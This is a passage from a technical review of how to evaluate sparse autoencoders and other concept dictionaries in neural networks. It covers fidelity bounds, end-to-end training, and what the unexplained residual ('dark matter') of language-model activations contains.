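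A head made of matrix multiplications and ReLUs always has a finite L. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives a valid L, though often a much larger one than necessary. Transformers also normalise activations between layers, which can greatly increase the distances between them. For example, scaling the vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) to length 1 increases the distance between them from 0.014 to 1.41, a factor of 100.

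The chain can be rewritten with the scores from earlier sections. If σ² is the total variance of the activations, RE² is FVU × σ², and so

FE ≤ L × σ × √FVU.

Because of the square root, raising variance explained from 99% to 99.99% divides FVU by 100 but the bound only by 10.

Fidelity error (FE) limits how much the loss can increase when h outputs logits, the numbers that a language model converts into probabilities. Moving the logits by a distance ε changes the loss on a token by at most √2 × ε, so the average loss increases by at most √2 × FE. But a large FE doesn't always raise the loss. For example, adding 5 to every logit produces a large FE but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

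### An example with two numbers

Suppose an activation is a = (u, v), where u is 10 or −10, v is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The head outputs v, and the sign of v decides the class, so u is irrelevant. The mean activation is (0, 0) and the total variance is 100 + 1 = 101. L is 1, because v can't change by more than the whole activation does.

A dictionary that keeps only u returns (u, 0) and explains 100/101, or 99%, of the variance. Its reconstruction error is 1. The head outputs 0 for every input instead of 1 or −1, so the fidelity error is also 1. Since u carries no information about v, no predictor that uses only u can have a lower error, and the chain is 1 ≤ 1 ≤ 1.

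The guarantee holds here but is useless, because an error of 1 is as large as the output. Guaranteeing an output error of at most 0.1 would require a reconstruction error of at most 0.1, which means a variance explained of at least 99.99%.

If a dictionary keeps only v, it returns (0, v) and explains 1% of the variance. Its reconstruction error is 10, but the output is exactly right, so the chain is 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 10.

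If the data are changed so that u is always 10 × v, and we again keep only u, the head still outputs 0 for every reconstruction, but a newly fitted predictor can determine v from the sign of u. Prediction recovered is then 100% for a concept that the head does not use, as with the jerseys that could predict "basketball" for a network that relied only on the ball.

| Number kept | Variance explained | Prediction recovered | Loss recovered | MCE | FE | L × RE |
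|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, independent of v | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 1% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| u, always equal to 10v | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two dictionaries can have the same squared reconstruction error and the same sparsity (L0) and still preserve different information, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). SAE A returns (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and SAE B returns (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Each uses one latent per input and has a total squared error of 0.25. A head that outputs the first number gives the correct output on both inputs with SAE B but makes an error on one with SAE A. The opposite is true for a head that outputs the second number.

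*The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes the difference as one between two ways to measure distance. Variance explained uses ordinary squared length, rᵀr, for the residual r = a − â. For small residuals, the KL divergence between the two predictions is approximately

½ × rᵀGr,

where the matrix G depends on how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction at the current activation. In the example, G gives u a weight of zero. Two activations can therefore be close in one distance and far apart in the other. The paper uses this geometry as motivation and does not compute G in its experiments.

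### How loose the bound is in an image classifier

Kůr and colleagues tested the chain on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used PCA, NMF, k-means, an SAE, and an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder, each with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. They repeated everything with three random seeds. For each run, they drew 25,000 validation images and used half for fitting and half for measuring the errors.

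They cut the network in two places. The first cut is immediately before the final layer, where the activation is a single vector of 2,048 numbers. The second is after the last residual stage, where the activation consists of 49 such vectors, one for each location in the image, and the head averages them before applying the final layer. Both heads are affine (they multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant), so L can be calculated exactly.

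FE would equal L × RE if the bound were tight. Before the final layer, FE was 25–27% of the bound, and after the last residual stage it was 9–11%. One reason is that L measures the head's sensitivity only in its most sensitive direction, whereas reconstruction errors spread over many directions. If a head multiplies one direction by 10 and nine others by 1, L is 10, but an error spread evenly over all ten directions grows only by a factor of √(109/10) ≈ 3.3. In the ResNet-50, this effect reduced the error to about 26% of the bound at both cuts.

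After the last residual stage, averaging over locations reduces the error further because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Identical errors at all 49 locations would not shrink, while independent errors would shrink to 1/√49, or 14%, of their original size. The measured errors shrank to about 38%. Multiplying 0.26 by 0.38 gives the observed 10%.

The ratio hardly varied across the 15 combinations of method and number of concepts. At a given cut, FE was therefore nearly proportional to RE, and a method with clearly better reconstructions also had clearly better outputs. So the two measures can agree closely even when the bound is loose.

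However, none of the five methods uses the head when looking for concepts. In the earlier comparison by Bhusal and colleagues, FACE did use the head, and the method with the best reconstructions no longer had the best predictions. Kůr and colleagues also tested only the end of the network, where the head is affine. In a deeper, non-linear head, the directions it is sensitive to can change from one input to the next.

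### How much a new head can gain

The gap between FE and MCE is the part of the output error that a better predictor could remove without any new concepts. MCE is impossible to compute because q may be any function, so Kůr and colleagues fitted two new predictors to the concept scores. One refits the decoder and head, and the other adds a small neural network as a correction. The better of the two reduced the error by at most about 9%. For k-means before the final layer, the error did not fall, because each cluster already received the average output of its members. Some other predictor might do better, so the test gives only a lower bound on the gap and cannot show that it is small.

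In language models the gap is clearly larger. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) left the SAE unchanged and trained small corrections to the weights of the layers after it. On Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 models, this removed 30–55% of the loss increase, leaving between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. The corrected layers receive only the SAE's reconstructions, so the concept scores must have contained information that the original layers could not use once it was decoded.

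The 9% and the 30–55% are in different units. For small errors, the loss increase grows roughly with the square of the error in the logits, and a 9% smaller error has a 17% smaller square, which is still well short of 30–55%. Chen and colleagues' training of the adapted layers had not converged after 15 million tokens, so more training might increase the gain. But some of the gain may come from correlations in text, like the sign of u in the example, rather than from information that the original model uses from these concepts.

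Low error at one layer doesn't guarantee low error when reconstructions replace the activations of several layers at once. When Chen and colleagues inserted SAEs at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the cross-entropy was 3.55 nats. The errors probably compound because the later SAEs receive activations already altered by the earlier ones, unlike those in their training data. Adapting the model around the three SAEs lowered the cross-entropy to 2.45 nats, which was better than a single SAE without adaptation.

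### When the contributions of single concepts add up

One way to explain a single prediction is to assign each concept a contribution so that the contributions sum to the output. Kůr and colleagues call this property attribution completeness and study three ways to calculate a contribution. Insertion starts with every concept score at zero and adds one concept. Occlusion starts with all the scores in place and removes one. Gradient-times-input multiplies each score by the output's sensitivity to it.

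If the decoder and the head are both affine, all three measures give the same contributions. These contributions plus the output for zero scores equal h(â), the output for the reconstruction, so they miss the original output h(a) only by the difference between h(a) and h(â). In the special case used by Vielhaben and colleagues, the complement counts as a concept and nothing is missing from â, so the sum equals h(a).

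If either part is non-linear, the contributions may not sum to the output. Suppose the output is s₁ × s₂ and both scores are 1, so the output is 1. Either concept alone gives 0, so the insertion contributions sum to 0. Removing either concept lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the occlusion contributions sum to 2. The gradient-times-input contributions also sum to 2.

Kůr and colleagues bound this discrepancy by M × √E‖s‖⁴, where M limits how quickly the gradient can change. In the example, M is 1, the bound is 2 and the actual discrepancy is 1. On the ResNet-50, the four affine decoders had discrepancies below 0.00002. With the non-linear decoder, the discrepancy reached 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion but never exceeded 0.25 for gradient-times-input. The bound on the total error was between 1,700 and 2,750, which is too loose to be useful.

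Good reconstruction does not indicate whether the effects of latents add up in a language model either. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six matched SAEs at one place in Gemma-3 1B, on copying, subject–verb agreement, and identifying the indirect object of a sentence. It measured how often a prediction of several latents' joint effect had the wrong sign, and how much was lost by using such predictions to choose between interventions. FVU was almost unrelated to either (correlations from −0.11 to 0.03). A measure of how far the joint effects depart from the sum of the separate ones was more strongly correlated with them (0.20 to 0.43).

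### Training on the output instead of the activation

The measures separate most clearly in experiments that change what an SAE is trained to preserve. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) trains SAEs on GPT-2 small with three objectives. A local SAE minimises the squared distance between a and â, as usual. An end-to-end SAE instead passes â through the rest of the model, whose weights stay fixed, and minimises the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the original one. An end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction is also trained to keep the activations of all later layers close to their original values.

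Braun and colleagues chose one SAE of each kind with similar loss increases, at the residual stream before layer 6. The last column gives the average length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the activation, excluding the first position of each text.

| SAE | L0 | Latents in use | Loss increase (nats) | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
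| End-to-end with downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The end-to-end SAE needs 60% fewer active latents than the local one for the same loss increase. With the same number of active latents, both end-to-end versions increase the loss less than 45% as much as a local SAE does. Increasing the dictionary size from 46,080 to 76,800 latents or doubling the training data did not noticeably improve local SAEs. The end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the local ones.

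The end-to-end SAE scores very poorly on variance explained. Even if its direction is perfect, a reconstruction with 31% of the activation's length has an error of at least 69% of that length, so the squared error is at least 48% of the squared length. At the first position, where GPT-2's massive activations occur, the reconstruction had only 11% of the original length, so the squared error is at least 79% of the squared length.

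The loss can stay low because GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each block uses it, which largely undoes the shrinkage. Some effect remains because later blocks add their outputs to the same stream, and these outputs are now larger relative to the shrunken activation. The end-to-end SAEs also reconstructed the activations' directions less accurately than the local SAE did. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs explained much more of the variance than before, but still less than the local SAE.

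Braun and colleagues also found a direction similar to the irrelevant u of the two-number example. Before layer 10, the first principal component almost coincides with the direction of the massive activations. At every position after the first, they replaced the activation's value along this direction with a value from another text. The KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the next 29 principal components.

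The local SAE reproduces the direction accurately anyway, because doing so lowers its squared error. The version with downstream reconstruction reproduces it poorly at later positions, where the correlation between the original and reconstructed values was only 0.26, compared with 0.996 at the first position, where the values matter more. In a map of both dictionaries, one region of latents that point partly away from this direction contained 593 from the local SAE and 2 from the other. A local SAE can thus use hundreds of latents for variation that has almost no effect on the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also describes the opposite case, in which a small component of the activation has a large effect on behaviour.

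A dictionary may also use extra latents to distinguish contexts. In the layer-6 dictionaries, some local latents respond to the word "by" only in particular phrases, such as "led by" or "directed by". The corresponding latents in the version with downstream reconstruction respond to "by" or "from" in many contexts. This is an informal observation about a few dozen latents, but it is consistent with that version using fewer latents.

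### Does the same output mean the same route?

An SAE that only has to preserve the model's output could do so by making later layers compute that output differently. For example, it might write a direction into the residual stream that a later layer can use but that the original model never uses for this purpose. The model's weights would be the same and the predictions would match, but the latents would describe a calculation the model doesn't normally perform. Braun and colleagues raise this objection to their own method.

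Two of their results suggest that it is a real problem. The end-to-end SAE moved the activations of every later layer much further from their original values than the local SAE did. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also found quite different latents, so there seem to be many ways to produce nearly the same predictions.

Their remedy is to add downstream reconstruction. This reduced the errors in later layers almost to the local SAE's level and made the latents similar across seeds, while keeping most of the gain in loss. On automatic interpretability scores for about 200 latents per SAE, this version did as well as the local one at a similar L0, and it scored higher in layers 2 and 6 at a similar loss increase.

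The remedy makes it less likely that the SAE leads to the same output by a different route through the later layers, but can't rule it out. It compares later activations by squared distance, so it has the same weakness as variance explained. The SAE may have to preserve variation in later activations that has no effect on the output, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge. The remedy may also barely penalise a small difference in a direction that strongly affects the output.

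Braun and colleagues also consider whether training on a measure makes it useless for evaluation. They argue that the aim is to explain the network's performance, so one should optimise for that directly. This is a good reason to train on the measure, but doing so makes a low loss increase weaker evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concepts.

### Combining the two objectives

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) suggests that a small correction late in training provides much of the advantage of end-to-end training. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which reduced the loss increase by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, this method generally matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same amount of data, except at an L0 of 20. At an L0 of 160, even training on squared error alone did about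 as well as end-to-end training, as expected if the objectives conflict less as reconstructions improve.

Other corrections, such as adapting the model or adding a small network after the SAE, had similar effects, but combining them with the fine-tuned SAE helped little more. Rank-2 corrections to the SAE's weight matrices, which can alter each matrix's output along only two directions, gave more than half the benefit. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a common source of error that is easy to correct. On this view, much of their loss increase comes from how they turn concepts back into an activation, not from missing concepts. However, at least half of the loss increase remained after the correction, so this explains only part of it.

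Karvonen also fine-tuned an SAE on the KL divergence alone. The validation loss was almost the same as with both objectives, but the squared error was much worse. Very different reconstructions can therefore give the model nearly the same loss, even when training starts from the same SAE. *ScopeSAE* (2026) also combines the two objectives but fine-tunes only the decoder. This keeps the concept scores fixed, so any improvement in the output must come from reducing the gap between FE and MCE.

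When Karvonen evaluated the end-to-end SAEs with SAEBench, they scored notably lower on four practical tests despite a similar cross-entropy. Two of these tests were changing one fact about a city without changing others and removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. Braun and colleagues had found no loss of interpretability, but they scored descriptions of latents and did not test the effects of editing the latents.

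Karvonen offers two possible explanations. The first is that end-to-end training has to process whole passages and can't shuffle activations from different texts, so the tokens in a batch are correlated. If that were the cause, larger batches should help, but increasing the batch size from 2 to 32 passages during fine-tuning made little difference. The second is that end-to-end latents are closer to the model's real computations, and that these are more entangled than the tests allow for. The three completeness measures can't show which explanation is right, because they depend only on activations and outputs, not on whether single latents are easy to edit.

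### Matching the original or improving on it

A reconstruction can also score higher on a measure of performance because it changes the model. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) trained 48 crosscoders, which are dictionaries shared between models, and tested a model's ability to call software tools when it ran on their reconstructions. All 48 made the model more accurate than its original activations did. The paper suggests that the reconstructions may discard noise while keeping the features that matter for the task. On a scale where the original model's performance is 1, all 48 would score above 1, whereas the changed answers would worsen their scores on KL divergence.

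The correlation between the training error and the size of the improvement was only 0.08 (95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.36). The interval includes moderate correlations, so this is weaker evidence that the measures diverge than the end-to-end experiments provide.

Output-based measures are not always better at telling SAEs apart. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, variance explained clearly separated fully trained SAEs from those with frozen random parts, but they report that the two kinds had similar cross-entropy and KL divergence. A small difference in loss could still matter, since 0.1 nats corresponded to about half of the training compute on the illustrative scaling curve used earlier. But if the losses really are close, it would be hard to tell a trained dictionary from a partly random one by loss alone.

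## What is in the part the concepts leave unexplained?

Researchers often use "dark matter" for the unexplained part of a model, meaning either the residual r = a − â of a particular SAE or the model's features that no dictionary has yet extracted. A feature here is a property that the model represents, whether or not any latent corresponds to it. The two senses overlap because a missing feature usually contributes to the residual when it is active. But a model can have a small residual despite a huge number of missing features, or a large residual with no missing features.

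### Features that no dictionary has extracted

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, called missing features "dark matter" in a note in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). His team had used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract 13 million features from Claude, Anthropic's language model, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which would mean that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, or more than a billion.

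The estimate assumes that the model has a separate feature for each place. If the model identifies an intersection by combining the features of two streets, far fewer features are missing. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a more direct comparison by Templeton and colleagues (2024). Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. Many of the SAE's latents were also unusable, since only 12 million still activated on any input, according to Gao and colleagues.

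Olah suspects that features below some level of rarity may be effectively impossible to extract without a breakthrough in methods. He considers each one less important because it is rare. Their rarity also means they may hardly affect variance explained. Suppose a billion features are missing and each is active on one token in a billion. On average, one of them is active on any given token. If that feature accounts for 1% of the activation's variance, the billion missing features together add only 0.01 to FVU.

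The opposite happened in the first SAE example. The encoder left a residual of (1, 0.5), although the dictionary's directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) could have reproduced the activation exactly.

### An error that larger dictionaries do not remove

If missing features were the only cause of the residual, larger dictionaries should keep lowering FVU towards zero. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and found that their curves fitted the results substantially better with a constant added. For SAEs with n latents, of which k are active on each token, they obtained

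FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term falls as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on its size. With k = 32, increasing the dictionary from 131,000 to 16.8 million latents lowers the first term from 0.22 to 0.10, while the second stays at 0.20. Raising k to 128 lowers the second term only to 0.18. The formula holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

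The constant describes SAEs of practical size, in which some of the error falls so slowly that it looks fixed. It cannot be a strict limit for every dictionary size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for each possible activation, which would let it reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, although it would explain nothing.

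The constant's value is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues fitted a constant of 0.09 for SAEs trained to make the best use of a given amount of compute, rather than to convergence. The constant in the formula above doesn't fall that low for any realistic k. But 0.09 is a long extrapolation, because the compute curve still gives an FVU of about 0.24 at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

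Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which a growing dictionary would capture extremely slowly. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, as expected if larger models have more features.

### Predicting the residual from the activation

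In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the residual to find out what it contains. They ran publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. This also excluded the massive activations at the first position.

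They mainly use linear regression. They fit a matrix B on 150,000 activations to make Ba as close as possible to the residual r, then test it on the other activations. The resulting R² is the share of the residual's variance that Ba predicts, averaged over the dimensions.

When the dictionary is missing a direction, a linear function of the activation can easily predict the residual. Suppose an activation is (u, v), with u and v independent, and the dictionary has a latent for u but none for v. The residual is (0, v), which a matrix can compute exactly from the activation. Now suppose the dictionary also has a latent for v, but the encoder outputs zero for values of v below 1.5. If v is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the errors in v are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the best linear function of the activation predicts only 7% of the variance in these errors.

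Across the SAEs that Engels and colleagues tested, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and it was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or higher L0. The matrix B did more than correct for reconstructions that were too short. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if B corrected only for that, its predictions would point in nearly the same direction as the activations. The cosine similarity between the predictions and the activations was only about 0.5.

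R² measures how much of the SAE's error is linear information that the SAE failed to capture. That information still needs an interpretation, so a high R² doesn't explain the residual. For example, an SAE that always returned the mean activation ā would leave the residual r = a − ā, which a linear function of the activation a predicts perfectly.

Engels and colleagues could predict the size of the error better than the error itself. A weighted sum of the activation's numbers predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, with the lowest values in the first and last few layers. This sum was a much better predictor than the token's identity, except in the first few layers. The number of active latents, the activation's length and the model's loss were also worse predictors.

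Missing features would also explain this. Suppose two perpendicular features are missing, one with a strength of 3 whenever it is active and the other with a strength of 2. The squared length of the residual is 9 if only the first is active, 4 if only the second is, and 13 if both are. Weighting the strengths along the two directions by 3 and 2 and adding the results gives exactly these values. The prediction is only approximate if the features overlap slightly or vary in strength.

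Large and small SAEs also tend to have high reconstruction error on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, though less well when the sizes differed more. Before training a larger SAE, researchers can therefore use a small one to find the tokens that the larger one will probably reconstruct poorly.

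### Three shares of the residual

Engels and colleagues call Ba the linear error and the remainder, r − Ba, the nonlinear error. In middle layers of the two Gemma models, the variance of the nonlinear error hardly changed as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. The nonlinear error stayed nearly constant even on individual tokens, while the linear error shrank. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size, although there were too few SAEs to be sure.

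In the journal version of the paper, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) fitted the total error of SAEs with W latents and an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^−0.317.

The exponent is negative, so the second term falls as the dictionary grows. The paper attributes this term to absent features, which larger dictionaries would learn. The nonlinear error is 0.122 at every size, so 0.186 − 0.122 = 0.064 of linear error remains however large the dictionary is. The table's values for two dictionary sizes are calculated from the fitted curves, not measured.

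| Part of the activations' variance | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 0.125 (40% of the residual) | 0.033 (15%) |
| Remaining linear error | 0.064 (21%) | 0.064 (29%) |
| Nonlinear error | 0.122 (39%) | 0.122 (56%) |
| Total FVU | 0.311 | 0.219 |

Making the dictionary 64 times as large reduces the error from absent features by nearly three quarters, but the total error by less than a third. Reducing the error from absent features to 0.01 would take about 47 million latents, and the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) would still be 0.196.

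The constant of 0.186 is close to the 0.189 that Gao and colleagues' formula gives for GPT-4 with 60 active latents. The two values come from different models, layers and types of SAE, so the match may be a coincidence. Both fits also assume that the trends continue beyond the sizes tested.

Engels and colleagues interpret the shares by modeling an activation as a sum of sparse features and a dense component, which has no sparse description. The residual then comes from features missing from the dictionary, the dense component, and errors that the SAE introduces by getting its directions and scores slightly wrong. They expect the linear error to contain mostly missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error to contain mostly errors introduced by the SAE.

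They tested this interpretation on artificial data with known errors. They used an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations, removed some latents to imitate missing features, and added random noise before the SAE to imitate the dense component or after it to imitate introduced errors. The added and estimated amounts had a correlation of 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for introduced errors. The method did not work as expected on sums of random directions, so it depends on the artificial data resembling real activations.

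### How different are the linear and nonlinear errors?

To check whether the linear and nonlinear errors behave differently, Engels and colleagues first tested how well a weighted sum of the activation's numbers predicts each error's squared length. Over 329 SAEs, the prediction was notably worse for the nonlinear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features.

They then took one SAE from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 16,000 latents, and trained a new SAE on each part of its error. The SAE trained on linear error left about 54% of the variance in its target unexplained (FVU), compared with about 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error. Its latents were also easier to interpret, with automatic interpretability scores about 5 percentage points higher over 1,000 latents from each SAE.

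Both differences are in the expected direction but small. An SAE trained directly on the linear error still left more than half of it unexplained, so that error does not consist only of features that more latents would capture. Explaining 41% of the nonlinear error does not show that it contains features either, because a dictionary of random directions explained 57% of the variance of ordinary activations in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, though that dictionary had more than 16,000 latents.

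Both the linear and the nonlinear error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues found that adding either one back to the reconstruction reversed a share of the loss increase roughly proportional to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear error. This doesn't show what the nonlinear error is, because the loss would fall whether adding it back restored information the SAE had missed or removed mistakes the SAE had introduced. Gurnee's finding that SAE errors often do more damage than random ones doesn't distinguish between these explanations either.

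### Would more specialised dictionaries find the missing features?

Work that Engels and colleagues cite gives some direct evidence that SAEs miss features. Templeton and colleagues found that how often a concept occurs predicts whether an SAE has learned it. Bussmann and colleagues (2024) found that some latents in larger SAEs represent features absent from smaller SAEs, while others split features the smaller SAEs already had. Only the first kind of latent fits the label "absent features", but both kinds could reduce the residual.

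If rare features are the problem, an SAE trained on a single subject should find more of that subject's features, because they are common in its training data. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training SAEs at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens) and comparing them with the general-purpose SAEs in Gemma Scope. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance across all L0 values and also had higher loss recovered.

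The latents also changed as expected. A medical SAE has latents for, for example, infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and hair cells in the ear. Some of the Gemma Scope latents that O'Neill and colleagues give for comparison respond to the articles "a" and "an", the word "often" and forms of "get". These are selected examples, but they fit the idea that a general dictionary uses its latents for frequent patterns.

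The medical SAEs left a residual that was smaller and harder to predict linearly, as expected if they had learned features that the general SAEs missed. But O'Neill and colleagues also report a higher value for the nonlinear error. Their formula defines this value as a share of the activations' variance, not of the residual, so a higher value would mean more nonlinear error. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the nonlinear remainder as smaller.

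The questions also share a uniform format, which O'Neill and colleagues chose so that the SAE would not have to learn many features of text structure. Some of the advantage may therefore come from adapting to the format rather than from finding medical concepts. The experiment supports the view that part of the residual consists of learnable features, but the improvement covers only one subject, so fully explaining a general-purpose model might require a very large number of such dictionaries.

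### Is the encoder to blame?

An SAE's encoder computes every score in a single step, so its scores may be poor even when the dictionary contains the right directions. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the trained directions of Gemma Scope SAEs but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that reconstructs each activation step by step, choosing latents that reduce the remaining error. They limited it to the same number of active latents as the original SAE.

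Gradient pursuit reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues suggest that it mainly corrects easy linear errors, such as reconstructions that are too short. A weak encoder is therefore not the main cause of the residual for these dictionaries. Using a better encoder during training might still help more, because the dictionary might then learn different directions.

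Information from earlier in the model predicted the error somewhat better. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the stream at layer 19 and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks between them. Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions of each of these components to predict the error at layer 20. Each reconstruction predicted between 4% and 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error and between 6% and 10% in the total error. The layer-20 reconstruction predicted 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error, but that figure is partly an artefact, because the reconstruction is itself used to calculate the error.

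*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that the residual contains information about how concepts combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". Claflin trained a second model to predict the residual from the scores of an SAE with 50,000 latents for OpenLLaMA-3B. One part of this model adds up the separate effects of the latents, and the other adds the effects of pairs. Together they reduced the error by 23.4%, but the pairs contributed only 4.5% of that improvement.

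The separate effects are weak evidence for a new kind of information. An SAE's decoder already adds a fixed vector for each latent in proportion to its score, so different decoder directions could produce the same correction. Claflin also measured the improvement with the SAE limited to 250 latents per token, where its FVU was 0.367, compared with 0.136 at its full 1,024. Some of the correction may therefore have compensated for this limit.

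Pairs of concepts mattered more when Claflin trained all the parts together. The pair effects alone then reduced the KL divergence by 8.6%, compared with 50.9% for the separate effects. So combinations of concepts may account for some of the residual, but the evidence comes from one layer of one small model.

### Dense features and noise

A dense feature is active on most tokens, unlike the rare features that SAEs are designed to find. If it has only one or two dimensions, a few latents that are always active can represent it. Dense information spread over many dimensions is harder to represent. If it varied equally in 1,000 perpendicular directions, 60 latents along those directions would capture only 6% of its variance. A large dictionary could capture more by having latents whose directions happen to fit each token, but it would need a very large number of latents.

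SAEs of different sizes and sparsities fail on much the same tokens. In *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, a thesis that includes the work on dark matter, Engels (2025) therefore hypothesizes that SAEs may systematically miss certain subspaces, and that these may contain dense features. The 0.064 of linear error that remains at every dictionary size in the fit for Gemma 2 9B is consistent with this hypothesis, but it could have other causes.

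If the hypothesis is right, one remedy would be to add a small linear channel beside the SAE to carry the dense information, as Engels and colleagues suggest. Delisle and Tan's PC1 bypass, a one-direction channel of this kind, lowered the content error only slightly in all but one model, so most of that error does not come from having to represent one dominant direction. A channel with more directions could lower the error further, but it would also make the explanation less complete, because its contents would reach the rest of the model without anyone having named them.

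Noise is harder to test for, because any part of the residual that nobody has interpreted could be called noise. If noise means variation that the model doesn't use, removing it should not make predictions worse. In the loss results, restoring either part of the residual improved the predictions, which is evidence against this kind of noise as the main explanation. Such noise may still account for some of the constant error.

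### Features with several dimensions

SAEs represent each feature by one direction, but some features need more than one. Language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as rings, which take up at least two dimensions. Engels reports in the thesis that models use these rings when computing their outputs. A dictionary can describe any point on a flat ring by using two latents as coordinates, but if only one latent is active at a time, it needs many directions around the ring.

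Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how quickly the number grows. Consider a feature that fills part of a d-dimensional sphere of radius t, and a dictionary that may use at most k latents for it, with k smaller than d. To keep every error below ε, the dictionary needs at least

C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C doesn't depend on ε. For a full ring with one active latent, an error of at most 10% of the radius takes 16 directions if scores may be negative, and an error of at most 1% takes 158. In four dimensions, the exponent is 3, so making the error ten times smaller multiplies the required number by about 1,000.

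This result makes the absent-features term harder to interpret. The formula implies that the error on such a feature can fall no faster than a power of the number of latents. A larger dictionary could therefore reduce FVU along a curve like the one for Gemma 2 9B by covering known features more finely, without finding any new ones.

However, the bound applies only if the feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active at once. The SAEs in that fit use about 60 latents per token, so the bound does not force them to split a two-dimensional ring. They may still split it, because sparsity favors using fewer latents.

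Dalili and Mahdavi prove a related result for SAEs that penalise the sum of the scores. Representing the point (3, 4) with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes scores of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. An extra direction (0.6, 0.8) represents the same point with a single score of 5. Adding such directions can therefore lower the training objective even when the original two already reconstruct everything. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

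### Curved structures in pieces

A ring is a simple example of a manifold, a curved structure on which nearby points have similar meanings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, the same few latents span the whole manifold and are active at every point. In shattering, different latents cover separate regions. In dilution, many latents with overlapping regions are active together, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

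They first tested this on artificial activations made from 48 known structures, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAE was best at capturing structures compactly when about four latents were active. With fewer, it broke structures up, and with more, it used redundant latents. They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and looked at concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. For each structure, the variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the structure's number of dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. For the concept of years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

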